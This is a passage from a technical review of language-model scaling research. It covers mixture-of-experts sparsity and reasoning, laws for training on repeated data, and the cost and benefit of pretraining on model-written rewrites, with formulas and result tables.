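*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* reports a stronger effect, in which adding experts eventually lowers reasoning scores. The researchers trained many 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, 32 billion of them from mathematical sources. They varied the width, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number of experts active on each token (2 to 16). They used TriviaQA and HellaSwag to test memorisation, and GSM8K and its variant GSM-Plus to test reasoning.

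With width and the number of active experts held fixed, each increase in the total number of experts lowered the training loss and improved the memorisation scores, but GSM8K scores rose at first and then fell. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter and got worse above or below that ratio. For 125 billion training tokens, that ratio gives a model with about 6 billion total parameters.

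The researchers suggest that a model with too few parameters lacks capacity, while one with too many spreads its training text too thinly. If the router shares tokens evenly, each expert trains on about 31 billion tokens in a model that uses 2 of 8 experts, but on about 1 billion in a model that uses 2 of 256. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this explanation in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. They found that routers settle early in training, which suggests that each expert then learns from a small and nearly fixed part of the text.

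Computation per token had a separate effect. Models with more active experts scored higher on GSM8K than others with the same training loss, and also than others with the same number of tokens per total parameter. Sparser models did better even at reasoning when the budget allowed few active parameters, but denser models did better when it allowed many.

Jelassi and colleagues had found that their MoE and dense models reasoned about equally well at equal loss. But most of their models had 64 experts or fewer, so they may not have been sparse enough to show a difference. In the Tokyo experiments, lower learning rates and smaller initial parameter values also improved reasoning at the same training loss, so active computation is not the only reason models with equal loss can reason differently.

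The researchers tried several ways to reverse the decline from too many experts:

- Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems raised scores overall, but the sparsest models still did worse.
- Taking the most common of 128 answers to each problem had the same result.
- Using more experts per token after training brought no lasting gain.
- Removing GSM8K's training problems, and synthetic problems based on them, from the pretraining text left the pattern in place, although it changed somewhat after reinforcement learning.

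The rise in loss on HumanEval and MBPP mentioned earlier came with a similar decline in scores. But the models in that experiment were trained on the same Python code four times, and Jha and colleagues found that four repetitions clearly harm MoE models, whereas dense models are not harmed until about eight. Repetition may therefore explain part of the decline in programming. It is less likely to explain the decline in mathematics, since most of the mathematical text was not repeated.

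The main experiment doesn't show that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio in general, because every model trained on 125 billion tokens and the ratio changed only when the total parameters did. The results fit a best size of about 6 billion parameters equally well. The researchers say that a larger corpus might favour sparser models, even for reasoning. The match with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 is also weak evidence, because that ratio comes from trading parameters against tokens at fixed compute, whereas adding experts here added almost no compute.

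The trillion-token run described earlier added mostly general web text. In that run, the GSM8K score rose only from 31.8% to 36.3%, while the TriviaQA score rose from 27.9% to 53.5%. The study supports the view that too much storage can hurt reasoning when data is limited, but it doesn't show that every kind of additional data improves reasoning.

### A minimum size set by the data

Wang and colleagues studied how the model size needed to infer missing facts from hidden rules depends on the facts themselves. They generated artificial networks of facts and trained models on them. Each fact was a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity, with random numbers in place of names. To test a model, they gave it the first two parts of an unseen triple that followed from the training triples and asked it to choose the third from ten options.

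Increasing the number of triples, entities or kinds of relation raised the best model size, while increasing the number of rules hardly changed it. To combine these effects, they defined a measure of complexity called graph search entropy:

H(G) = N_e · (log λ + H_r)

N_e is the number of entities. The other two terms describe a random walk through the network. Log λ is the greatest average uncertainty about which entity comes next, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording which entities are linked. H_r is the average uncertainty about which relation the walk follows. The best model size rose roughly linearly with this measure, at 124 parameters per bit, and a linear fit accounted for 85% of the variation. At that rate, the best model size for a network with 10,000 entities and 8 bits of uncertainty per entity is about 10 million parameters.

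They checked the line against FB15K-237, a sample of a real database with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. The predicted size was very close to the observed size. This is encouraging, but they tested only one real network. The trends were also noisier when they wrote its facts as English sentences instead of random numbers.

"Best size" here means the smallest model that reaches the lowest loss. Larger models could match that loss if training stopped before they overfitted. Training repeated the data much more than ordinary pretraining does. The main experiments ran for 10,000 steps of 1,024 triples, which would be 33 passes through a network the size of FB15K-237.

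The estimate of 2 bits per parameter for memorised facts comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), whose experiments used controlled sets of facts, such as countries' capitals. At that rate, a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

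Much of the gap between these figures and the 0.008 bits per parameter that Wang and colleagues found for reasoning comes from how each study counts bits. In FB15K-237, one step of a random walk gives at most 13.8 bits about the next entity and 7.9 bits about the relation. Over 14,505 entities, the graph search entropy is therefore at most about 0.3 million bits. Specifying which of all possible triples the database contains would take about 5.8 million bits if the facts followed no pattern. That is at least 18 times the graph search entropy, though patterns in the facts would reduce the difference.

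There are other reasons to doubt that the 124-parameter figure applies to ordinary pretraining. The entities in the training data had random numbers for names, so nothing a model learned about one helped it with another. In real text, what a model learns about rivers in general applies to each particular river. Wang and colleagues therefore expect natural language to need fewer parameters than their law predicts. Their models also had to answer without writing intermediate steps, and a model that can write them may need less capacity.

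### The old size threshold for step-by-step answers

Only very large models used to be good at writing out their reasoning steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples, usually eight, before each question and compared the results with those from examples that contained only answers. The worked examples improved accuracy only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. They lowered accuracy in most models below 10 billion, which tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

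To see which errors a larger model corrects, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62B version of PaLM, a Google model. The model had misunderstood the question in 20 of them and left out one step in 18. The 540B version corrected a substantial share of both kinds of error. But they warned that model size often varies together with other factors, such as training compute.

That threshold no longer holds. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters. The models often wrote out their reasoning even when told to give only the final answer, so the researchers also forced direct answers by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems. On the ones where models had written at length despite the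 instruction, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and step-by-step answers 46.9%. Small models have probably improved because they now train on far more text, including worked solutions, but the experiment did not test the cause.

It is less clear whether larger models still gain more from writing out their steps. Ariel and colleagues looked at eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. They counted the series in which larger models gained more:

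| Benchmark | Compared with answers on request | Compared with forced answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The apparent advantage of size therefore depends on the benchmark and on how researchers obtain the direct answer. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which covers text classification, found that long reasoning improved Qwen3-8B by only 0.3 percentage points, but improved the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 by more than 5 points. The three models come from different developers, so size is only one of many possible explanations.

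### Where larger reasoning models do better

Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b. They ran every model ten times on each question. The larger model led by an average of 6.4 percentage points in the Qwen3 pair and 7.4 in the gpt-oss pair, but the lead varied widely by subject:

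| Subject | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gain | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 64.3% | 68.4% | 4.1 | 62.1% | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| Physics | 55.6% | 62.9% | 7.4 | 62.9% | 64.7% | 1.8 |
| Chemistry | 62.2% | 73.2% | 11.0 | 50.6% | 68.0% | 17.4 |
| Programming | 55.3% | 58.6% | 3.3 | 62.4% | 63.7% | 1.3 |

Chemistry shows the largest gain in both pairs, and without it the average leads would be about 4.9 and 4.0 points. Chemistry questions often require recall as well as inference. Programming shows the smallest gains, and its questions mostly test whether a model can work out what a program does, which takes little outside knowledge. This fits the idea that extra parameters help recall most, but the small gains there are partly a ceiling effect. The smaller models already scored 88% and 96% on the half of the programming questions that ask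 for a program's output.

Lin and Huang give a different explanation. They picked out the questions that the larger model answered correctly at least 60 percentage points more often than the smaller one. Of 2,919 questions, only 115 met this threshold for Qwen3 and 106 for gpt-oss. They then had Gemini 3 Pro compare a correct answer from the larger model with a wrong one from the smaller. In its descriptions, the larger models tended to work out what conditions a solution must meet, use them to rule out possibilities, and check intermediate steps against them. The smaller models relied more on trial and error, and their first mistakes were mostly in turning the question into mathematics or in carrying out the steps.

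The descriptions are plausible, but the method was likely to produce descriptions like these. The prompt included which answer was correct and instructions to list reasons for that model's success, so Gemini could have presented an ordinary slip as a difference in strategy. The selected questions are also only about 4% of the total, so they reveal little about the many questions where the larger model was only slightly more reliable.

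These comparisons also don't control for training compute. Training a dense 32B model takes four times as much compute as training an 8B model on the same number of tokens. The gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, and the larger one uses only 4 of its 128 experts on each token, so the difference in computation is smaller than the sixfold difference in total size. The larger model of each pair reasoned better, but a smaller model trained on more or better text, with as much compute as the larger one, might have closed some of the gap.

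## When unique data runs out

A smaller model can make up for its size by training on more text only while unused text remains. After that, the developer has to train it on the same text again. One full pass through a dataset is an epoch. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the total number of training tokens is D = U(1 + R). Raising D by repeating text takes as much compute as raising it with new text, but the model learns less from each repeated token, and after enough passes the model gets worse.

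### Why mathematics and code run short first

*Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code and mathematical text among the kinds of data already acutely scarce.

A developer can enlarge a general web corpus fairly easily, but good mathematical text is much harder to find. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that a fixed-size specialised dataset therefore becomes a smaller share of the mix as the training budget grows. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a mathematical web dataset, has about 73 billion tokens. A single pass through it would supply 5% of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, but only 0.5% of a 15-trillion-token run. Repeating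 the dataset restores its share but risks overfitting, in which a model memorises details of particular documents and its loss on unseen text rises.

### Discounting repeated tokens

The first widely used law for repeated data came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters on web text. At equal compute, an 8.7B model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. To describe this, they replaced D in Hoffmann's formula with a smaller quantity, the effective data:

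D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

R* is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to D, so repeated text is worth almost as much as new text. As R grows, D′ levels off at U(1 + R*), or about 16 times the unique data. By this formula, 4 epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and 44 epochs are worth 15.1.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* discounts extra parameters in the same way as repeated data. Beyond the size that would be compute-optimal for one pass over the unique data, each additional parameter counts for less. The fitted constant is about 5 for parameters and 15 for repeats, so extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra passes do. The law therefore favours a smaller model and more epochs than Hoffmann's. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations, a model 27% smaller than Hoffmann's law recommended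 reached a lower loss.

In this formula, more passes or more parameters can never increase the loss, but in the experiments they sometimes did. Some models' loss began to rise partway through training, for example in runs of 44 epochs, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their law does not account for this.

### Adding a penalty for overfitting

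Lovelace and colleagues count every repeated token in full and charge for overfitting separately. The simplest form of their law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

The last term is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of extra passes and parameters per unique token. The estimated value of P is 0.023 for web text with standard settings, so for a model with as many parameters as unique tokens, the term adds 0.023 to the loss for each extra pass.

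A penalty that grows with N might seem to favour small models. At fixed compute it does the opposite. If C = 6·N·U(1 + R), then R·N = C/(6U) − N, and the penalty becomes

P·(C/(6U²) − N/U)

This falls as N rises, because a larger model uses up the compute budget in fewer passes over the data. A more detailed version of the law, with separate exponents for passes, parameters and unique tokens, fits the data better and has a steeper penalty for passes than for model size. Under that version, the best plan above a certain compute budget is to enlarge the model and make fewer passes.

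Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model each law predicted would be best with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The three middle columns below show the parts of the loss predicted by the detailed version of their law, calculated from the published constants.

| Law | Model and epochs | Size term | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Measured perplexity |
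| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann, counting repeats as fresh | 700M, 10 epochs | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff | 950M, 7 epochs | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace | 2.2B, 3 epochs | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 17.73 |

Going from the 700M model to the 2.2B model raises the data term by about 0.24, but lowers the size term by 0.14 and the penalty by 0.23. The winning run used only 0.7 training tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20. Its model was twice as large as any that Lovelace and colleagues had used to fit the law, so the prediction held outside the fitted range.

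With half the compute, the models sized by the three laws had reached 18.95, 18.65 and 18.48, so doubling the budget worsened the result under the first two laws and improved it only under the third. The gaps were smaller on 19 language-understanding tasks, where the 2.2B model averaged 1.34 bits per byte and the other two averaged 1.38 and 1.40.

### Why the two laws disagree

Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the basic constants (E, A, B, a and b), which Muennighoff and colleagues took from Hoffmann's training runs instead of estimating them from their own. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-pass runs, which repeat no data. Constants fitted to those runs explain 99%.

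The discount on extra parameters mostly compensated for this error. With the corrected constants, the parameter that sets its strength rises from about 5 to more than 3,000, which effectively turns the discount off, and Muennighoff's formula then favours larger models and fewer epochs. The discount also vanished when Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to their own runs, which is why the refitted formula gives a larger model than Hoffmann's law in the table.

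This explains the formula's advice but not Muennighoff's direct test, in which the smaller model did better. That test compared only two models, and loss changes slowly near the best split, so the result is weak support for a general rule. Lovelace's law is also limited because it is based on models with up to about 1 billion parameters, trained for at most 16 epochs.

The best split also depends on the training settings. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly towards zero at each step, which makes memorising harder. Raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P from 0.023 to 0.007, or about 70%. It also raised the loss of models that saw their data only once, so it helps only when data is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million unique tokens, the higher setting helped above about 3 × 10^18 operations.

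At 10^19 operations on the same data, Lovelace's law gave a 3B model trained for 2 epochs under standard weight decay, which reached a perplexity of 23.13. Under strong weight decay, it gave a 1B model trained for 6 epochs, which reached 20.34. Strong regularization thus partly restores the older preference for smaller models and more passes. Without it, more compute can hurt even when Lovelace's law sets the model size and number of epochs. With 500 million unique tokens, perplexity rose from 17.73 at 2 × 10^19 operations to 18.16 at 3 × 10^19.

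### What a repeated token is worth

In both laws, the value of repetition comes from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong (2026) measured it directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* For each repeated run, they found how much fresh text a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss in a single pass. Suppose four passes over 1 billion tokens match one pass over 3 billion fresh tokens. The last three passes, which contain 3 billion repeated tokens, then reduced the loss as much as 2 billion more fresh tokens would have, so each repeated token was worth two thirds of a fresh one.

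In models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token repeated in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token. Repeated tokens were worth less in later epochs, and their value fell faster when the model had fewer training tokens per parameter. Over eight epochs, repeated tokens averaged about 0.65 of a fresh token at 300 training tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5. The average fell to half a fresh token after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

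Chai and Xiong also compared repeated runs with runs on fresh text at equal compute. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, was about

0.0203·(R·N/U)^1.07

The simplest form of Lovelace's penalty also uses R·N/U, and the exponent is close to 1, so a second set of experiments supports that form. For four epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, the formula gives an extra loss of about 0.01 bits per byte, which agrees with Muennighoff's finding that four epochs do little harm.

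The formula also explains why studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. The best number of epochs falls as models grow only if the amount of unique data stays the same. When every model had 1 billion unique tokens, the best number fell from 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion.

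For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss from a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 operations. Up to that amount of compute, the best plan increases model size and epochs about equally, and ignoring the harm from repetition raises the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte. Lovelace's test used almost eight times as much compute on the same amount of data. The choice between the laws therefore has a large effect only when compute is plentiful relative to data. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their limit probably comes earlier than it would for a well-regularized model.

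The arrangement of the repeats matters too. Repeating each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of returning to it in later epochs, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repeating only part of the data can also harm the model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and found the most damage when a medium-sized set of documents recurred a moderate number of times. At the largest scale tested, the worst case was equivalent to losing about a third of the compute.

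### Fixed data and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text to find how low the loss can go when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. With standard weight decay, adding epochs or parameters eventually led to overfitting, and a 1.4B model did worse than a 600M one. They estimate that the best loss this approach can reach is 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With it, every increase in size helped, and the loss followed

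L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. By this formula, a 1.4B model is already within about 0.04 of the lowest loss that any single model can reach on this data. Regularization stops extra parameters from doing harm, but they soon have almost nothing left to add.

Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better than enlarging one model. The models in such an ensemble are trained separately from different random starting points. An ensemble of three 300M models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues suggest that each model learns different features of the data. Extrapolating both the number and the size of the models to infinity gives an estimated loss of 3.17, which the standard approach would need about five times as much data to match. The best ensemble they trained, of five 1.4B models, matched the standard approach with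 3.75 times as much data.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a small model can keep much of its advantage. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight 300M models and trained a new 300M model on that text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They tested the ensembles and distilled models on physical common sense and school-level science questions, where scores improved along with the loss. None of those benchmarks requires long chains of reasoning.

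### Repeating mathematics and code

Almost all of these results measure loss on general web text. The evidence on mathematics and code is thinner, and most of it also concerns loss and not problem-solving. Four studies looked for the best number of passes:

- Li and colleagues mixed one specialised dataset at a time with fresh web text. They kept the total tokens per parameter fixed, at more than 100, and let extra passes replace web text.
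- Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed small target datasets with fresh web text in more than 2,000 runs. Most of their detailed results are for German text, but they report consistent patterns for mathematical web pages.
- Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, used 100 million tokens of formal mathematics and code. These made up 80% of the mix, so each extra pass also lengthened training.
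- Chai and Xiong repeated code from GitHub with no other text, giving each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter.

| Study | Repeated text | Best number of passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Li and colleagues | Code | 4 to 5 |
| Sedova and colleagues | Small target datasets | Up to 15 to 20 |
| Wang and Kanamori | Formal mathematics and code | 16 at 50M parameters, 8 at 80M and 520M |
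| Chai and Xiong | Code alone | About 3 |

Mixing in fresh text appears to make repetition safer. Sedova and colleagues attribute their high repetition counts to the constant supply of new web text, which acts as a regularizer. The target data was often a tiny part of the mix. For a 539M model with 50 million target tokens, the best share was 1.9%. This may partly explain why their counts are much higher than Li's, although Li and colleagues found that the amount of unique data hardly changed the best count.

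The best number of passes over the data for a small model can be a poor guide for a larger one. In Wang and Kanamori's experiments, 16 passes were slightly better than 8 at 50 million parameters. At 520 million, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 with half the training tokens, and 4 passes were worse than 8. Wang and Kanamori used the same unique data at every model size. Li used more unique data for larger models, and the best number of passes rose slightly with size.

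Li and colleagues found that, with mathematics held to a fixed share of the training mix, four passes over a quarter of the mathematics text were only slightly worse than one pass over all of it. Datasets with lower loss tolerated more passes, and mathematics tolerated the most. Chai and Xiong found almost the reverse. Heavy repetition did more harm when a source's mix of tokens was more predictable, and it harmed code the most. Neither pattern is a safe general rule, because Li and colleagues tested four datasets mixed with web text, while Chai and Xiong tested seven sources, each used alone.

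Instead of repeating data, developers can have a model rewrite the documents or accept slightly worse ones. In Sedova's experiments, training on documents from just below the top 1% by quality eventually gave better results than training on the top 1% alone, because there were far more of them and the model saw each less often. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code can double the effective data for ordinary language tasks, but this doesn't help a developer who is short of code.

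The preprint of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has the clearest result for reasoning itself. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 3.2 3B, a general model from Meta, on 4 billion of MegaMath-Web-Pro's 73 billion tokens. They measured accuracy on the word problems in GSM8K and MathQA and the competition problems in MATH.

| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | Average of all three |
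| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B tokens, original settings | 38.4% | 14.4% | 30.6% |
| 4B tokens, smaller batches | 44.5% | 17.6% | 34.5% |
| 4B tokens, smaller batches, repeated | 44.1% | 19.7% | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight repeated runs | 53.0% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| 73B tokens, original settings | 49.5% | 23.4% | 39.2% |

Repetition itself added only 1.3 points to the average and left the GSM8K score about the same. Smaller batches, which update the parameters more often, added 3.9 points, and the ensemble added 4.8. Strong weight decay did not help here, although it was very useful on web text.

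The ensemble of eight 3B models beat a single model trained on about 18 times as much mathematical text. But running the ensemble takes about as much computation as running one 24B model, so it partly replaces data with more computation per answer. The run on 73 billion tokens also kept the original batch size. Smaller batches helped so much with 4 billion tokens that, with them, the model trained on the larger dataset might have beaten the ensemble.

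## Synthetic pretraining text and the best model size

A developer who runs short of natural text can have a language model rewrite it instead of training on it again. The rewriter receives one document and an instruction to write a new version in a different form. A student model then trains on the rewrites as ordinary pretraining text, usually mixed with natural documents. FinePhrase is a public collection of such rewrites. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, produced them by rewriting educational web pages as mathematical exposition, FAQs, tables and tutorials, with about 338 million rewrites in each style.

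Individual rewrites can be very bad, as several examples in Roberts and colleagues' 2026 study of rewriting show. A 1B model turned an advertisement for a geometry kit into a word problem, with a solution that multiplies 62 by 5 to get 252, then multiplies 252 by 5 to get 258. SmolLM2 turned a list of geological maps into a one-line arithmetic question unrelated to maps. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the rewriting styles and did not measure how often such errors occur. Even so, they found that training on rewrites lowers a student model's loss, most of all on mathematics and code.

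### The rewriting law

Their formula adds the rewrite fraction R, the share of training tokens that are rewrites, to Hoffmann's law:

L(N, D, R, T) = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

T is the number of natural tokens available. The first two terms are Hoffmann's size and data terms. F is Lovelace's penalty for repetition, which shrinks as rewrites dilute the natural text and is zero until the run has used all of that text once. The new element is E(R), a floor that depends on the rewrite fraction:

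E(R) = E₀ − u·ln(1 − (1 − p)R) − v·ln(q + (1 − q)R)

This comes from dividing the test text into two parts, one that natural documents cover better and one that rewrites cover better, with weights u and v. Rewrites cover the first part p times as densely as natural text does, and natural text covers the second part q times as densely as rewrites do. As R rises, the first logarithm increases the loss because natural text makes up less of the mix, and the second reduces it because rewrites add coverage of the part that natural text covers less well.

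With the constants fitted to general text, the floor is 0.806 bits per byte without rewrites, 0.723 when a third of the tokens are rewrites, and 0.790 when all of them are. Using rewrites for just a tenth of the tokens (R = 0.1) lowers the floor to 0.730, which is about 92% of the possible gain.

The formula assumes that rewriting changes only the loss floor, which would make the best split between parameters and tokens at a given training compute the same for every rewrite fraction. Roberts and colleagues checked this by finding the best split separately for each fraction. The best token counts were 0.85 to 1.28 times the shared estimate, and using the shared estimate raised the loss by at most 0.0015 bits per byte. A statistical test detected a difference between fractions, so the assumption is only approximately true, but the error is too small to matter for choosing a model size. Rewriting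 affects the best size mainly through the compute it requires.

### What generated text costs

For each token it produces, the rewriter reads about one token of the source document and writes one token. Each step takes about 2 operations per rewriter parameter. If Nr is the rewriter's size, total compute is

C = 6ND + 4·Nr·R·D

Generation therefore takes 2·Nr·R/(3N) times as much compute as training. This ratio applies when a rewrite is as long as its source and only one student trains on it, and it excludes the compute used to train the rewriter. The last column below shows how much total compute rises if the student doubles in size while the rewriter and the number of tokens stay the same.

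| Rewriter | Student | Rewrite fraction | Generation compared with training | Effect of doubling the student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 22B | 0.32 | 1.6% | +98% |
| Same size as student | Any size | 1 | 67% | +60% |
| 123B | 8B | 1 | About 10 times | +9% |

When the writer is much larger than the student, enlarging the student adds little to the total, while doubling the tokens doubles it. The condition for the best split becomes

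b·B/D^b = (1 + 2·Nr·R/(3N))·a·A/N^a

The right-hand side is larger than before, so the data term has to be larger too, which means fewer tokens and a bigger model.

The size of this shift depends on the size of the model that writes the text. The following estimates assume 10^23 operations of total compute, and that synthetic tokens are as useful as natural ones and follow the corrected Chinchilla constants. If generating the text takes no compute, the best model has about 29 billion parameters and trains on about 570 billion tokens. If a 123B model has to write every token, the best model has about 62 billion parameters and trains on only 116 billion tokens. If the rewriter is instead always the same size as the student, total compute is (6 + 4R)·ND. This is still proportional to N times D, so the best split between parameters and tokens stays the same.

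The 123B and 8B sizes come from *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The tenfold figure overstates how much compute that study used for generation relative to training, because the 123B model generated only short mathematics questions and a 72B model generated the much longer answers. Generating text with the 72B model takes about 144 billion operations per token. Training the 8B student takes 48 billion per token, and it made three passes over the data, so generating the answers alone took about as much compute as the training. The 123B model also had to process the source documents, which took additional compute that depends on their length.

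### Rewriting when natural text is plentiful

Roberts and colleagues first studied the case where a developer has more natural text than the training budget can use. They trained models on mixtures of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and FinePhrase rewrites, with eleven rewrite fractions from 0 to 100%. Most runs used between 3 × 10^18 and 9 × 10^19 operations. They measured loss in bits per byte on Paloma, a collection of 16 text sources, and on the reference answers to question-answering, mathematics and code benchmarks.

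For Paloma, the estimated best fraction rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at 10^22 operations. For mathematics and code, it reached 100% within the tested range of budgets. Under the law, the whole rise comes from a fall in the compute needed to generate a rewritten token relative to the compute needed to train on it. Generation takes the same compute per token whatever the student's size, while training takes more in a larger student, so this ratio falls as budgets grow. If generation took no compute, the law would give the same best fraction at every budget.

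They then trained several models with 10^22 operations each, not counting generation. The largest had 21.9 billion parameters and trained on 76 billion tokens, or 3.5 tokens per parameter.

| Model and training tokens | Rewrites | Paloma | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21.9B on 76B | 0% | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 0.731 |
| 21.9B on 76B | 32% | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 0.700 |
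| 21.9B on 76B | 50% | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 0.698 |
| 21.9B on 76B | 100% | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 0.719 |
| 13.8B on 120B | 74% | 0.988 | 0.801 | 0.520 | 0.696 |
| 9.7B on 172B | 100% | 1.107 | 0.788 | 0.507 | 0.710 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct on 11T | – | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 0.709 |

The run with 32% rewritten text, the fraction predicted to be best, had the lowest Paloma loss of the four 21.9B runs, and that loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. Using only rewritten text cut the mathematics loss from 1.33 to 0.80, but the 32% mix achieved 92% of that reduction. A developer who wants a general-purpose model can therefore keep most of the natural text and lose little mathematics performance.

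The Paloma figure is an average over very different sources. A third of the improvement at 32% came from a single source, which contains code in many programming languages and has an estimated best fraction of about 89%. For ordinary web pages and Wikipedia, the best fraction was zero at every budget tested. The 32% figure for general text is therefore a compromise between sources, and a developer who cares about different text should expect a different best fraction.

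These experiments also give one of the few direct estimates of the best split for mathematics. At 10^19 operations, the best ratio was 3.8 tokens per parameter for question answering, 7.3 for mathematics and 11.5 for code. This agrees with the 2025 finding that code needs more data per parameter than factual recall. The ratio for mathematics falls between the other two at this scale, but at 10^22 operations the estimates are 7.8, 8.2 and 17.7, which puts mathematics close to question answering.

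Two runs in the table used only rewritten text and equal training compute. The 9.7B model, trained on more tokens, did better than the 21.9B model on mathematics and code but worse on Paloma. Generating the extra tokens brought its total compute to about 6% more than the larger model's. When training on rewritten text, too, a smaller model with more tokens was better at predicting mathematical solutions, but only slightly (0.788 against 0.800).

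The mathematics results need more caution than the Paloma ones. At 10^22 operations, the measured loss was 14% above the forecast for mathematics and 32% above it for code. The gains were also uneven. Going from no rewrites to 50% lowered the loss from 0.825 to 0.450 on a cleaned version of GSM8K, but raised it from 2.79 to 3.14 on TheoremQA, whose questions require applying theorems. All of these numbers are losses on given solutions, not accuracy.

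### Whether the rewriter passes on its own training data

SmolLM2's training data included FineMath, Stack-Edu and StarCoderData, which are richer in mathematics and code than FineWeb-Edu. Its rewrites may carry some of what it learned from them into the student's training text. In that case the developer is indirectly using better documents rather than getting more out of the same ones. Roberts and colleagues suggest this to explain why the best fraction for mathematics and code reaches 100%.

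Even the best student runs were well behind the rewriter on mathematics and code, which fits this account. The law predicts that a student would need about 6 × 10^22 operations to match SmolLM2's instruction-tuned version on mathematics and 4 × 10^23 on code. The figure for code is almost four times the compute used to train SmolLM2 itself.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. At most 0.8% of the lines in any style of rewrite are code, which seems too little to halve the code loss. But a sample of the natural pages contained almost no code, so even this small amount may have had a large effect. Across the 16 Paloma sources, the best rewrite fraction was unrelated to how much better the rewriter was on that source. The best fraction tended to be higher where a model trained only on natural text did badly, though the correlation was weak. This suggests that rewrites help by filling gaps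 in the original corpus, regardless of where the added material comes from.

Synthetic text helps less when the original corpus is better. Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered web collection, on which models reach a lower Paloma loss. The best fraction of synthetic text, ignoring the compute needed to generate it, fell from 33% to about 8%, and the reduction in loss from adding it fell from 0.083 to 0.006 bits per byte.

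### Whether a student can surpass its rewriter

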